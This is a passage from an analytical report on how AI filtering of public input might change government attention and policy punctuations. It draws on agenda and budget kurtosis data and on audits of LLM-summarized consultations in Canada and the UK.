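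The bursts vary widely in size. If the number of follow-up alerts varies at random (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events), about 41 percent of original alerts trigger no follow-ups when r is 0.9. But a few set off very large bursts, so the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. The problems behind those few alerts need not differ from the rest.

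Published work supports the general mechanism. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart found that friction and cascades each contributed to sudden shifts of attention in Belgium in the 1990s. They expected the balance between the two to depend on how many people were involved and how much they communicated. The draft chapter adds that separate groups limit a cascade's size. Democrats and Republicans in Congress organize separately and may respond to different cues, so a scare in one party does not automatically spread to the other. A shared AI system that sent both parties the same alerts would weaken that limit.

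News coverage is a likely route for such feedback. *Policy Punctuations* warns against treating the news as an independent input, because media scholars have found that it often follows what policymakers are already doing. If a ministry's filter counts articles, a minister's speech about wells can produce coverage that raises the ranking of wells, and the higher ranking can prompt another speech. Software could also lower r. A filter that recognized 3,000 near-identical emails as one campaign would pass on one alert, where busy mailroom staff might report a flood of mail.

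A ministry could measure r by recording what prompted each alert, since r equals the share of alerts prompted by other alerts. If r did not rise after offices adopted AI filters, and bursts of attention stayed in proportion to the events behind them, the prediction would be wrong.

Policy data alone may not show whether a jump came from a cascade or from long neglect. In *Questions for Week 12*, a set of university course notes, Baumgartner (2011) wrote that friction and cascades are hard to distinguish in a study of three countries, and asked students how they would solve the problem. The ministry's files could help. After sharpening, they should contain years of ignored signals, and the correction should roughly match the backlog. After a cascade, most of the signals should be recent and refer to one another, and policy may go further than the problem requires and then retreat.

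### Does AI end the shortage of attention?

All five predictions depend on attention being scarce, and AI might end that scarcity. Software can read every letter, and a government can run more copies when it needs more reading done. *Artificial intelligence and the end of bounded rationality*, a viewpoint article about leadership in organizations, asks whether AI will let leaders move from boundedly rational decisions to fully rational ones. If so, a theory based on Simon's account of human limits would no longer describe governments well.

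The objection is right about the lower levels of government, where reading and sorting take up much of the work. But political leaders still take up topics more or less one at a time, and Jones and Baumgartner argue that choosing among topics is subject to the same distortions as weighing evidence about one of them. Suppose a cabinet can seriously consider 100 items a year and its ministries prepare 400 good ones. If AI raises the number of good items to 4,000, the cabinet goes from considering one in four to one in forty, and its choice of those 100 matters more. Some recent writers on AI in government still assume that policymakers' attention is scarce. Fourie and colleagues, for example, do so in their 2026 principles for using LLMs, but they do not test the assumption.

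The objection would become much stronger if leaders also let AI choose among problems and decide what to do about them. Human attention would no longer limit those decisions, although money, courts and votes in parliament still would. Until leaders do this, AI moves the shortage of attention to more senior officials.

### Epistemic boundedness

Officials may also have plenty of information but be unable to tell whether to trust it. *Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* (2026), an essay by Yushim Kim, Jieun Kim and Taeuk Kim, calls this epistemic boundedness, meaning that people can't verify whether available information is true or what it rests on. The essay argues that this now limits how rationally administrators can decide more than a lack of information does. LLMs are its main example, because their reasoning is opaque and they can produce plausible but wrong statements.

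In the model, AI filtering shifts information costs from finding problems to checking them. Suppose a ministry screens 1,000 possible problems a month, of which 50 are real. Its software flags 90 percent of the real ones and, by mistake, 10 percent of the rest. That makes 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so about a third are right. Officials who believe every alert will overreact 95 times a month. If they can't check the alerts and therefore give each one a third of the weight of a confirmed report, they will underreact to the real problems. Where they would have acted on a confirmed gap of 10 units, they will now wait until the gap is 30. Unverifiable information can therefore cause sharpening even when the filter catches 90 percent of real problems.

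*Administrative Decision-Making with Generative AI* proposes two remedies. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the LLM to work from. The other is standing procedures for verifying AI-generated content. Retrieval can make a claim in a summary easier to check, because an official can open the letter it came from. It doesn't help much when the summary omits a letter, since there is no claim to check.

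To check for omissions, a ministry could have staff read a random sample of the original messages. In the earlier example, 60 of the 40,000 messages were about the wells. A random sample of 400 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one of those, and a sample of 2,000 has a 95 percent chance. At two minutes each, reading 2,000 messages over three months takes about five hours a week. Staff would still have to recognize that one odd letter mattered, and the sample of 2,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of including the driller's letter.

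### The five predictions compared

Several of these predictions can be true at once in different parts of the same government.

| Prediction | Most likely when | What would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing: smaller, more frequent changes | One office can act alone, has a reason to act, and draws on independent sources | Responses come no sooner, and corrections are no smaller or more frequent | Jones and Baumgartner on error accumulation; effect of AI inferred |
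| Moved bottleneck: earlier warning, same policy | Bargaining and vetoes are a higher barrier than detection | Laws become smaller and more frequent under unchanged voting rules and party balance | Baumgartner on decision costs; effect of AI inferred |
| Sharpening: longer delays, larger corrections | The filter drops rare signals or overweights one theme | Problems with rare signals get corrections as early as before, and no larger | Jones and Baumgartner on overweighted indicators; Sahoo makes a speculative argument about AI |
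| Synchronizing: many areas change together | Offices share a model and lack other channels | Offices with the same model are no likelier to miss the same problems or change in the same years | *Policy Punctuations* on independence; effect of shared models inferred |
| Cascades: alerts set off more alerts | Filters treat other offices' alerts or news coverage as new evidence | The share of alerts prompted by other alerts does not rise, and bursts stay in proportion to events | Walgrave and Vliegenthart on imitation; effect of AI inferred |

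## What decades of agenda and budget data show

The main studies of agendas and budgets use data from before governments had LLMs, so they can't settle any of the five predictions. They show how uneven policy change was when people did all the filtering of information, and at which stages it was most uneven. Some also cover places where information began to reach leaders more freely, which is the closest historical parallel to a change in how information is filtered.

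### How researchers turn an agenda into numbers

Most of the agenda data come from projects in which researchers collect every item of one kind that an institution produces, such as hearings or laws, and sort the items by topic. The American Policy Agendas Project, which began in the early 1990s, uses 19 major topics. Researchers in about two dozen countries now run similar projects, and the Montesquieu Instituut, a Dutch research institute, notes that their shared coding scheme lets them compare countries and types of agenda.

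The researchers then calculate each topic's share of the year's total and how much that share changed:

d = 100 × (this year's share − last year's share) ÷ last year's share

If the environment takes up 4 percent of congressional hearings one year and 6 percent the next, the percentage change in its share, d, is 50. Nineteen topics over 50 years give about 950 annual changes, which researchers pool into one distribution. For budgets, they use money instead of counts, usually adjusted for inflation and split into narrower categories (62 in the American data).

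This method measures percentage changes in each topic's share of hearings, so it shows no change if Congress doubles its hearings on every topic. A share can't fall by more than 100 percent, but it can rise by much more than that. Small topics produce most of the extreme values. When the total number of hearings stays the same, three more hearings raise a topic's share by 300 percent if it had one before, but by only 3 percent if it had 100.

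### Sharper changes at later stages

In 2003, Jones and colleagues used 15 American data sets, built from 305,486 observations, to test whether institutions that make action harder have more punctuated output, with many small changes and occasional large ones. Kurtosis, their measure of this pattern, averaged about 6 for what they called inputs (elections, newspaper coverage and the stock market), 23 for policy processes such as hearings and laws, and 72 for budgets. Every series had a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution.

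Within these groups, kurtosis did not always increase with friction. Laws face more friction than hearings but had a kurtosis of about 24, compared with about 29 for hearings. When Jones and colleagues instead fitted curves to the distributions, laws had the heaviest tails of any policy process, as the theory predicts. They also found that governments enter new areas in larger jumps than they leave old ones.

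*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) extended the test to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. Institutions in the same country face the same problems, so the researchers attribute differences between them to how the institutions work. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pairs of similar activities. American executive orders, which need only the president's signature, have an L-kurtosis of 0.25, compared with 0.32 for Belgian ones, which need the whole cabinet. In Denmark, questions to ministers have an L-kurtosis of 0.27, compared with 0.35 for a group that combines parliamentary proposals and interpellations (formal challenges to the government, which only parties can make).

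The table below shows the average of the published values for each stage, with kurtosis first and L-kurtosis in brackets. It uses 0.25 as the L-kurtosis for Danish radio news because the published figure, 0.025, is almost certainly a misprint.

| Country | Inputs | Policy processes | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12.1 (0.26) | 28.7 (0.26) | 61.3 (0.51) |
| Denmark | 12.0 (0.25) | 23.6 (0.29) | 142.6 (0.46) |
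| Belgium | 15.6 (0.24) | 15.8 (0.30) | 57.8 (0.64) |

Budgets are far more punctuated than everything else measured in all three countries. It is much less certain that policy processes are more punctuated than inputs. That difference disappears in the United States when measured by L-kurtosis, which Baumgartner and colleagues consider more accurate, and nearly disappears in Belgium when measured by ordinary kurtosis.

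Part of the budget gap could come from the narrower categories, because changes within a broad topic partly cancel out. But this can't be the whole explanation, because total American federal spending, which isn't divided into categories, has an L-kurtosis of 0.54. That series starts in 1800 and includes several major wars.

At the early stages, where AI filters would mostly be used, L-kurtosis is already about twice the normal distribution's 0.12, even for news coverage, where switching topics is easy. This suggests that limited attention and imitation matter on their own, and that better filters have room to help. L-kurtosis rises much more at the budget stage, where bargaining and routine dominate. That fits the prediction that the bottleneck would move, with officials learning about problems sooner but policy changing no faster.

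Elections explain less of this than one might expect. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by Peter John and Will Jennings of the speech in which the British monarch reads out the government's plans. Only six of the 27 largest shifts in the speech's priorities came in a new government's first year, so most happened while the same people stayed in power.

### Friction and imitation in Belgium

Walgrave and Vliegenthart tried to separate friction from cascades with data from Belgium in the 1990s. They used 10,555 questions and interpellations from 12 parties in parliament, and 180,265 news items from nine newspapers and television channels. They tracked each party's attention to 25 issues weekly and each outlet's attention daily.

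The researchers first predicted each change in a party's attention from its own recent changes and the time since its last surge of interest, to represent friction. They then predicted it from other parties' recent changes, to represent cascades, and finally from both sets of factors. Each time, they measured the L-kurtosis of the part of the changes that the prediction didn't explain. If friction causes punctuation, this part should be closer to a normal distribution once friction is accounted for. They repeated the analysis for the media.

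| L-kurtosis | Original | Friction removed | Cascades removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0.757 | 0.450 | 0.636 | 0.446 |
| Media | 0.606 | 0.463 | 0.559 | 0.443 |

Removing friction accounts for most of the reduction in L-kurtosis. Removing cascades as well lowers it by only another 0.004 in parliament and 0.020 in the media. Cascades mattered more for television than for newspapers and for opposition parties than for governing ones.

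The friction estimate is probably too high because questions are rare. The 279 combinations of party and issue averaged only 0.16 questions a week each over 237 weeks, so most entries are zero and a single question looks like a spike. A question one week and none the next registers as a rise followed by a fall, so last week's change helps predict this week's even if nothing is holding the party back. The cascade estimate may also be too high, since Walgrave and Vliegenthart acknowledge that a party that hears about an event late can look like an imitator. With friction and cascades both removed, L-kurtosis is still about 0.44, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

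Cascades had a small effect in the 1990s, but AI could make it larger. Walgrave and Vliegenthart expect imitation where many competing actors can act independently and with little effort, see one another's moves and face quick rewards or penalties. Belgian members of parliament needed their party's consent before asking a question. Automated alerts passing between offices would need nobody's consent and almost no effort, so they would meet more of these conditions, though it is less clear whether offices compete in the relevant sense.

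### When leaders start hearing more

Authoritarian governments offer a rough test of whether policy depends more on hearing about problems or on being free to act on them. An autocrat needs fewer people's agreement, which should make policy smoother. But censorship and frightened subordinates keep bad news away, which should make policy more punctuated. If the second effect is stronger, information can matter more than the need for agreement, which would be encouraging for anyone who hopes AI filters will smooth policy.

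*Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) compares budgets within four countries whose political freedom had changed. For Russia, Turkey and Brazil, it groups years by their ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties. For Malta, it compares British colonial rule, colonial self-government and a recent decade of independence.

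| Country | L-kurtosis in less free years | L-kurtosis in freer years |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 0.652 (British rule) | 0.569 (self-government), 0.499 (independence) |

In all four countries, budgets were less punctuated when politics was freer. But the differences are small, and budgets in Russia's less free years still appear less punctuated than those in Turkey's free years. Turkey's free period covers only six years and 161 budget changes. In Brazil, ordinary kurtosis gives the opposite result, rising from 87 in the less free years to 231 in the freer ones. Malta's figures for independence were so sensitive to small budget items that the researchers excluded spending below one million euros.

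The differences are larger in Hong Kong and mainland China. *How Authoritarianism Intensifies Punctuated Equilibrium* (Lam and Chan, 2015) found that L-kurtosis in Hong Kong fell from 0.713 in 1946–1985 to 0.49 in 1985–2007, as the political system opened up. *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* (Chan and Zhao, 2016) found an average L-kurtosis of 0.87 for yearly spending changes in 28 Chinese regions from 1995 to 2012, compared with 0.37 to 0.54 for the national budgets of democracies.

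Chan and Zhao also ranked the regions by labor disputes per person, which they treated as a warning sign that officials could not ignore. Regions with more disputes tended to have less punctuated budgets. The rank correlation was −0.276, which means that in a random pair of regions, the one with more disputes has the smoother budget about 64 percent of the time. This is weak support for their explanation, because regions differ in many other ways. Guangdong, the least punctuated region they mention, is also a major industrial center, and its officials may just be better at budgeting.

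China's system of "letters and visits", which lets citizens complain about current policy, is more relevant to AI filters. Government offices process more than 10 million cases a year, according to Chan and Zhao. Yet officials often try to make complaining harder or riskier, and problems outside current priorities seldom get through. A government can evidently take in a huge number of complaints and still have extremely punctuated budgets. Nobody knows how punctuated they would be without the system, but faster reading alone seems unlikely to fix them.

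Differences between political regimes are an imperfect guide to the effects of AI, mainly because political freedom changes so much at once. It affects what people dare to report and makes it riskier for leaders to ignore them. An AI filter changes neither directly. If a county official has already removed the bad news from a report, even an accurate LLM summary will omit it.

Freedom can also make agreement harder. *Policy agendas and regime liberalisation*, a thesis on Hong Kong from 1975 to 2016, argues that elections increase both bargaining and the exchange of information. If so, L-kurtosis falls because the added information lowers it more than the added bargaining raises it. If AI improved information without adding bargaining, its benefit could in principle be larger than these comparisons suggest. It could also be much smaller, because leaders' incentives would stay the same.

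Shafi and Mallinson (2023), in *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context*, compared policy change across political systems during a global crisis. They suggest that the crisis was too visible for autocracies to suppress information about it. By the same reasoning, AI filters should matter least for problems that everyone can already see, so contaminated wells in one valley would be a better test of their effect than a pandemic.

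Administrative capacity may be a closer parallel than regime type, because an AI filter adds capacity without changing the constitution. Friction is the usual explanation for punctuated budgets. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Budget Punctuations*, Epp and Baumgartner (2017) also examine the complexity of issues and the capacity of institutions. In the valley, complexity and capacity could have opposite effects. The ministry would have more capacity to read letters, but it would still have to work out how a disused airfield, sick calves and kitchen taps are connected.

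### Is attention the same as policy?

In *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project*, Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin (2015), the best-known critics of the agenda projects, object that the data measure attention and not the content of policy. A law that tightens limits on a pesticide and a law that abolishes them each count as one law on the same topic. If a government passed the first in one year and the second in the next, the data could show no change, even though policy had reversed.

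Jones and the political scientist James Adams debated this with Dowding and colleagues, who replied in *Attention, Content and Measurement*. One reply to the criticism is that researchers can use a coding scheme as a starting point for studying content, by finding the relevant laws and then reading them. Another is that budgets have less of this problem, since doubling the spending on a program is a change in policy. But a budget line still doesn't show what the money buys.

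Because an agenda consists of attention, the criticism matters much less for whether AI changes agendas than for whether people are better off. Nineteen topics are also too coarse to show which problems within a topic officials missed. If hearings on air pollution replaced hearings on well water, the environment's share would stay the same.

Another challenge comes from research suggesting that governments respond roughly in proportion to what the public wants. In the thermostatic model, developed by the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, people ask for more spending when it is below the level they prefer and less when it is above. As politicians adjust spending, the public's demand for further change weakens, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm.

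The two accounts can be reconciled. When policy catches up with a steadily growing problem in occasional jumps, its average response can still be exactly proportional to the problem. Thermostatic studies estimate that average response, while kurtosis describes how unevenly it arrives. Wlezien himself co-wrote a 2009 study with Jones and Baumgartner that found fat-tailed budget changes in several countries.

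But the two approaches lead to different expectations about AI. If governments already respond well to public opinion on prominent subjects such as defense and welfare, a better filter would add little there. Most of its benefit would come from obscure problems about which the public has no opinion yet.

### Why an effect of AI would be hard to see

Even if AI had already changed a government's agenda, the usual measures might not show it. Suppose a ministry has used AI filters long enough to give three yearly changes for each of 20 topics, or 60 observations. If the true distribution were normal, the standard error of kurtosis would be about

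√(24 ÷ n) = √(24 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.63

so estimates between roughly 1.8 and 4.2 would be unremarkable. That might be tolerable, but no agenda series has turned out to be normal.

Fat tails make the sampling error of kurtosis much larger, because it depends on the eighth powers of the changes. Jones and colleagues found that a double-exponential distribution, which has a kurtosis of 6, fitted all their series except budgets. For that distribution, the 24 in the formula becomes 1,188, and the standard error with 60 observations rises to about 4.4. Reducing it to 0.63 would take nearly 3,000 observations, or 150 years of data on 20 topics. The formula is meant for large samples, so it gives only a rough estimate of the error with 60 observations.

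The same problem affects existing comparisons. The 2003 article uses the formula for normal data to give House hearings a standard error of 0.15, which makes the gap between hearings and laws look enormous. That standard error is suitable for testing whether hearings are normally distributed, but not for ranking two fat-tailed series. Kurtosis estimates are also unstable. For *New York Times* coverage from 1946 to 1994, the 2003 article reports a kurtosis of 10, and the 2009 article reports 27. One likely reason is that the earlier article left out changes of more than 1,000 percent.

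Short series also tend to produce low kurtosis. With 60 observations, kurtosis can't exceed 58, whatever the true distribution. The figure of 85 for American budget authority rests on about 3,000 observations from five decades. A researcher who compared it with the kurtosis from three years of AI use would be certain to find that budgets had become smoother, even if nothing had changed. Comparing periods of equal length avoids this mistake, but the sampling error would still be large.

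L-kurtosis is steadier, but AI filtering may change it only slightly. The regime changes in Russia, Turkey, Brazil and Malta came with differences of only 0.03 to 0.08 per step, and a new filter in one ministry is a much smaller change than a new political system. Workman and Thomas (2024) note a debate over whether L-kurtosis measures punctuation as the theory defines it. Neither measure, applied to pooled changes, would show whether different policy areas had begun to change at the same time.

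If ministries adopt AI filters at different times, researchers can follow thousands of individual complaints and measure how long each takes to get a response. These more detailed records would provide far more observations than yearly topic shares, but researchers would learn little from them about cabinet priorities.

AI is also changing how researchers measure agendas, because software now does some of the topic coding. Switching to a new program could make the data show punctuations that never happened. Suppose a topic accounts for 10 of 1,000 hearings, and the new program wrongly assigns 1 percent of the other 990 to it. The topic would appear to about double in the year of the switch. Recoding the earlier years with the same program would remove most of that jump. Recoding would not help if the ministry and the researchers used the same LLM and it misread the same messages. The minister's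 summary would then omit the letters about the wells, and the researchers' data would not show that anyone had written about contamination.

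## Tests of AI summaries and rankings of public input

Agenda and budget statistics can't yet show whether AI has changed what governments notice, but researchers can test AI summaries and rankings by comparing what people wrote with what officials received. The most detailed test of this kind comes from Canada. In October 2025, the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what to include in a new national AI strategy. It received about 64,600 responses to 26 questions from 11,383 people.

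According to ISED's report on the results, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used four LLMs from four companies to read the responses and sort them into themes. Staff reviewed the work at several stages and required a success rate of at least 90 percent. They then drafted the report, partly paraphrasing and partly copying the LLMs' output.

### The Canadian audit

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) checked how well the report reflected the responses on two of its eight topics. After removing French, very short and off-topic responses, Mahajan had 2,496 on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. The official summary of each topic is six sentences long.

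The audit compares texts by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (3,072 of them in this case) that software calculates from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. A respondent's coverage score is the cosine between that person's response and the closest sentence in the summary:

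c(i) = max [cos(eᵢ, s₁), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)]

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's response, and s₁ to s₆ are the embeddings of the six sentences. If a response has similarities of 0.30, 0.35, 0.62, 0.41, 0.28 and 0.33 with the six sentences, its coverage score is the highest of these, 0.62, so one close match is enough for a high score.

To judge whether the average score was good, Mahajan replaced the official summary with six responses picked at random, recalculated everyone's score, and repeated this 2,000 times. On education, the official summary averaged 0.514, which was 9.1 percent below the random responses' average of 0.565. On trust, it averaged 0.533, which was 8.0 percent below their average of 0.579.

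Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. By this rule, the summaries excluded 421 people (16.9 percent) on education and 422 (15.3 percent) on trust. Mahajan also used software to group similar responses into clusters, and an LLM named most of the clusters based on ten typical responses from each. Exclusion rates varied widely between clusters.

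| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |
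| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building Trust through Education and Regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

On education, the first two clusters in the table contain 22 percent of respondents but 69 percent of the people excluded. On trust, the clusters expressing distrust and rejection contain 19 percent of respondents but 65 percent of the people excluded. Mahajan concludes that AI summarization favors views compatible with a consensus and so makes the public look more united than it is.

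Some critical clusters do not fit this account. Only 0.7 percent of the people skeptical about AI in education counted as excluded. The trust topic has a similar cluster, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness", with 415 people. The clusters in the table account for all but about ten of the exclusions on trust, so at most about 2 percent of these skeptics counted as excluded. Half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, a higher rate than among people who rejected AI outright, even though the summary's first sentence is about transparency and governance. The coverage score must therefore reflect something besides dissent.

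### What the coverage scores can and can't show

The overall exclusion rates contain almost no information about the summaries. In a normal distribution, 15.9 percent of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, so Mahajan's rule would count roughly that share of people as excluded under almost any summary. If ISED improved a summary and everyone's score rose by 0.2, the average would rise equally, and the same people would still count as excluded. The differences between clusters are more informative because the rule doesn't determine them in advance.

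The random responses also had two advantages over the official summary. They were in the same everyday style as the other responses, while the summary is in official prose. Each was a person's full answer to as many as three questions, so six of them probably contained far more text than six official sentences. Mahajan's methods include a version of the official summary rewritten to remove differences in style, but the article doesn't give its score, which would show how much style matters.

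The shortfall is also less clear-cut than it looks. On both topics, the official score is about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores were normally distributed, about 2 percent of them would be at least that low, but Mahajan reports less than 0.1 percent. On a second measure, which compares the whole spread of opinion with the spread of the six sentences, the trust summary was only 0.8 standard deviations worse than the random average.

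Cosine similarity may not be a good measure of quality. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compared LLM-written justifications for Romanian laws with the official ones and found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between cosine similarity and an LLM judge's ratings of how well the two matched. This result isn't decisive, because the study used a different embedding model and much longer texts, and LLM judges make mistakes. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, which produced the same result for 86 to 91 percent of people. Two unrelated rules that each excluded 16 percent of people would agree on 73 percent by chance, so the method is reasonably stable for groups but unreliable for individuals.

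Mahajan acknowledges that the score doesn't distinguish exclusion from fair generalization. If a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement, the score may be low even though the summary includes the respondent's point. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

A comparison of key phrases is also inconclusive. Mahajan extracted 2,272 phrases from the education responses and 30 from the summary. About 77 percent of the summary's phrases appeared in the responses, but only 13 percent of the responses' phrases appeared in the summary. Even an accurate six-sentence summary can't contain most of the phrases that 2,496 people used, so Mahajan is wrong to argue that compression in good faith would make the two figures roughly equal.

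Reading the summaries is a better check. According to Mahajan, the critics of educational technology worried about data exploitation and about companies taking control of the technology in schools. The education summary mentions neither worry, though it includes job losses, environmental harm and mental dependence on AI. In the discussion of trust, the people with the highest exclusion rate doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable. The last sentence of the trust summary reports strong skepticism about generative AI but links it to a demand for strict regulation. An official who read only that summary would think the skeptics wanted more oversight, when some of them doubted that oversight would work.

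The audit and the text of the summaries are good evidence that ISED's short summaries left out particular criticisms. They are much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because staff reviewed the software's output and drafted the report, and Mahajan did not score a summary written entirely by people. A civil servant limited to six sentences might well have dropped the same points. The audit also leaves out a separate section of the report that describes respondents as divided between optimism and skepticism.

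The later web version, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, cuts the trust topic further, to three bullet points, and omits the sentence about strong skepticism. A person or an LLM could have made these cuts.

### Comparisons with human coders

British officials have tested AI against people doing the same job. Most of these tests concern Consult, a tool developed by the UK government's Incubator for AI. For each question in a consultation, Consult proposes a list of themes and officials edit it. An LLM then tags every response with the themes it contains. Consult sorts responses rather than summarizing them, but the resulting counts largely determine what a summary emphasizes.

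The tests measure agreement with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the software's tags that a reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's tags that the software found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer tags a response with themes A and C and the software finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's evaluators average the F1 scores over all responses.

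In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a separate report with the same main title, covers a much larger consultation on disability benefits, with 125 reviewers. The figures for a review of water regulation come from a UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

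| Test | Material | F1, AI and people | F1, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 responses | 0.76 | 0.81 (earlier test) |
| Consult, water regulation | Sample of responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 70,738 answers (17,000 for two people) | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| CAT, people worked without the AI's answers | 11 questions | 0.75 | – |
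| CAT, people corrected the AI's answers | 7 questions | 0.93 | – |

The software's measured agreement with people is higher than people's agreement with one another, but the two CAT results show that the design of the test matters. When the Department for Transport compared the software with people who had not seen its answers, F1 was 0.75. When reviewers started from the software's answers and corrected them, F1 was 0.93. The share of human-approved themes that the software had found also rose, from about 75 to 90 percent. The two designs used different consultations, which may explain part of the difference, but people who correct a finished answer also tend to leave in things they would not have written themselves.

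In the disability test, every reviewer started from Consult's answers, which nearly guarantees the headline result that reviewers agreed with Consult more often than with one another. Suppose two reviewers each leave 80 percent of the answers unchanged and rarely make the same correction. Each then agrees with Consult 80 percent of the time, but they agree with each other only about 64 percent of the time. The actual figures were similar, with reviewers leaving 73 percent of answers unchanged and pairs of reviewers giving identical answers 65 percent of the time.

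The press release on water regulation states that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to find a match. If it had matched each group just 59 percent of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them 83 percent of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and by that measure Consult is only slightly ahead.

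The safest estimate is therefore the 0.75 from the test in which people worked without seeing the software's answers. That is a reasonable result, because people also disagree with one another. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62 percent of responses. The Department for Transport also found that, where it could compare the two, agreement between its tool and people was generally at least as high as agreement among people. For common themes, then, an LLM seems to be about as good as another competent human coder.

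When the software was wrong, it more often missed a theme than assigned one that didn't apply. Reviewers in the disability test added 19,047 tags and removed 6,498, and the Scottish reviewers added about twice as many as they removed. Errors were no more common for people who reported a disability, and the Department for Transport found no systematic differences between the demographic groups it checked. These comparisons don't show whether errors were more common for people with unusual views.

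### Views that few people express

A filter can do well on common themes and still miss the rare ones, which matter most for the prediction that AI will sharpen policy change. The Scottish test provides the most direct evidence. Both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list of themes. Consult used the label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which means they saw a reason where Consult had recorded none.

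Not all of the 793 cases were missed ideas. Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. When the researchers went back to the responses, they also found that the original long list from Consult's LLM had contained most of the missing themes. Those themes dropped out when the software condensed the list and officials edited it.

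This suggests that keeping the long list and letting staff search it would be an inexpensive safeguard. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay by the governance scholar Beth Noveck on the Reboot Democracy website, makes the broader demand that officials be able to trace every summary back to the underlying evidence, and that the people a summary represents be able to challenge it.

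The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes separately, so the main themes don't fill all the available places. Staff then read a random sample of responses large enough to be about 95 percent confident that the tool missed no main theme. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a theme that 5 percent of people raise, they need to read only 59 responses. They would need to read about 2,000 to have the same chance of seeing a mention of the contaminated wells.

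Human coders have the same difficulty. The department's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A sample of 200 would include a letter about the wells only about 26 percent of the time. If it didn't, a coder who later came across one would have to realize that the list needed a new theme. An LLM reads every message, so it could well do better if it is instructed to report what it finds.

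Without such instructions, there is reason to expect a model to favor the majority. Jackson, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large AI Models Have a Prioritization Problem* that models trained to prioritize prevalent information will underrepresent the variety of voices and reflect the perspectives that dominate their training data. They do not think this is inevitable, and they propose changes to training material, training objectives and institutional safeguards. Their argument, like the similar point from Fourie and colleagues about training data, is weaker for summaries than for drafting. The Scottish test fits it only partly, because the model initially picked up most of the rare themes.

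### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Whether AI would synchronize policy changes depends on whether offices using different models miss the same things. The Romanian study offers some indirect evidence. Lucau and Voicu gave descriptions of 15 proposed laws to six LLMs from three companies and asked for the most likely official justification for each law. They ran every model five times on every law, producing 450 texts, and an LLM judge compared these with the official justifications on a five-point scale.

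The three commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged between 4.63 and 4.64, and Meta's three open-weight models between 3.75 and 4.00. The higher-scoring models also wrote about twice as much, and the judge tended to give longer texts higher scores, so length may explain part of the gap. All six did well on laws that implemented European Union directives or changed procedures, where justifications follow a standard pattern. They did worse on proposals with particular local motives, for which they gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones. They averaged 3.93 on a proposal that set aside money for a specific religious institution, compared with 4.53 on the easiest kinds of law.

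The models largely had trouble with the same laws, even when they came from different companies and differed in size. Buying from several suppliers might therefore give a government less protection than it expects. But two models that have trouble with the same law can still make different mistakes, by giving different false reasons for it. Some of the difficulty also comes from the task. If the real motive for a law isn't in its text, a human adviser with only the text would also have to guess.

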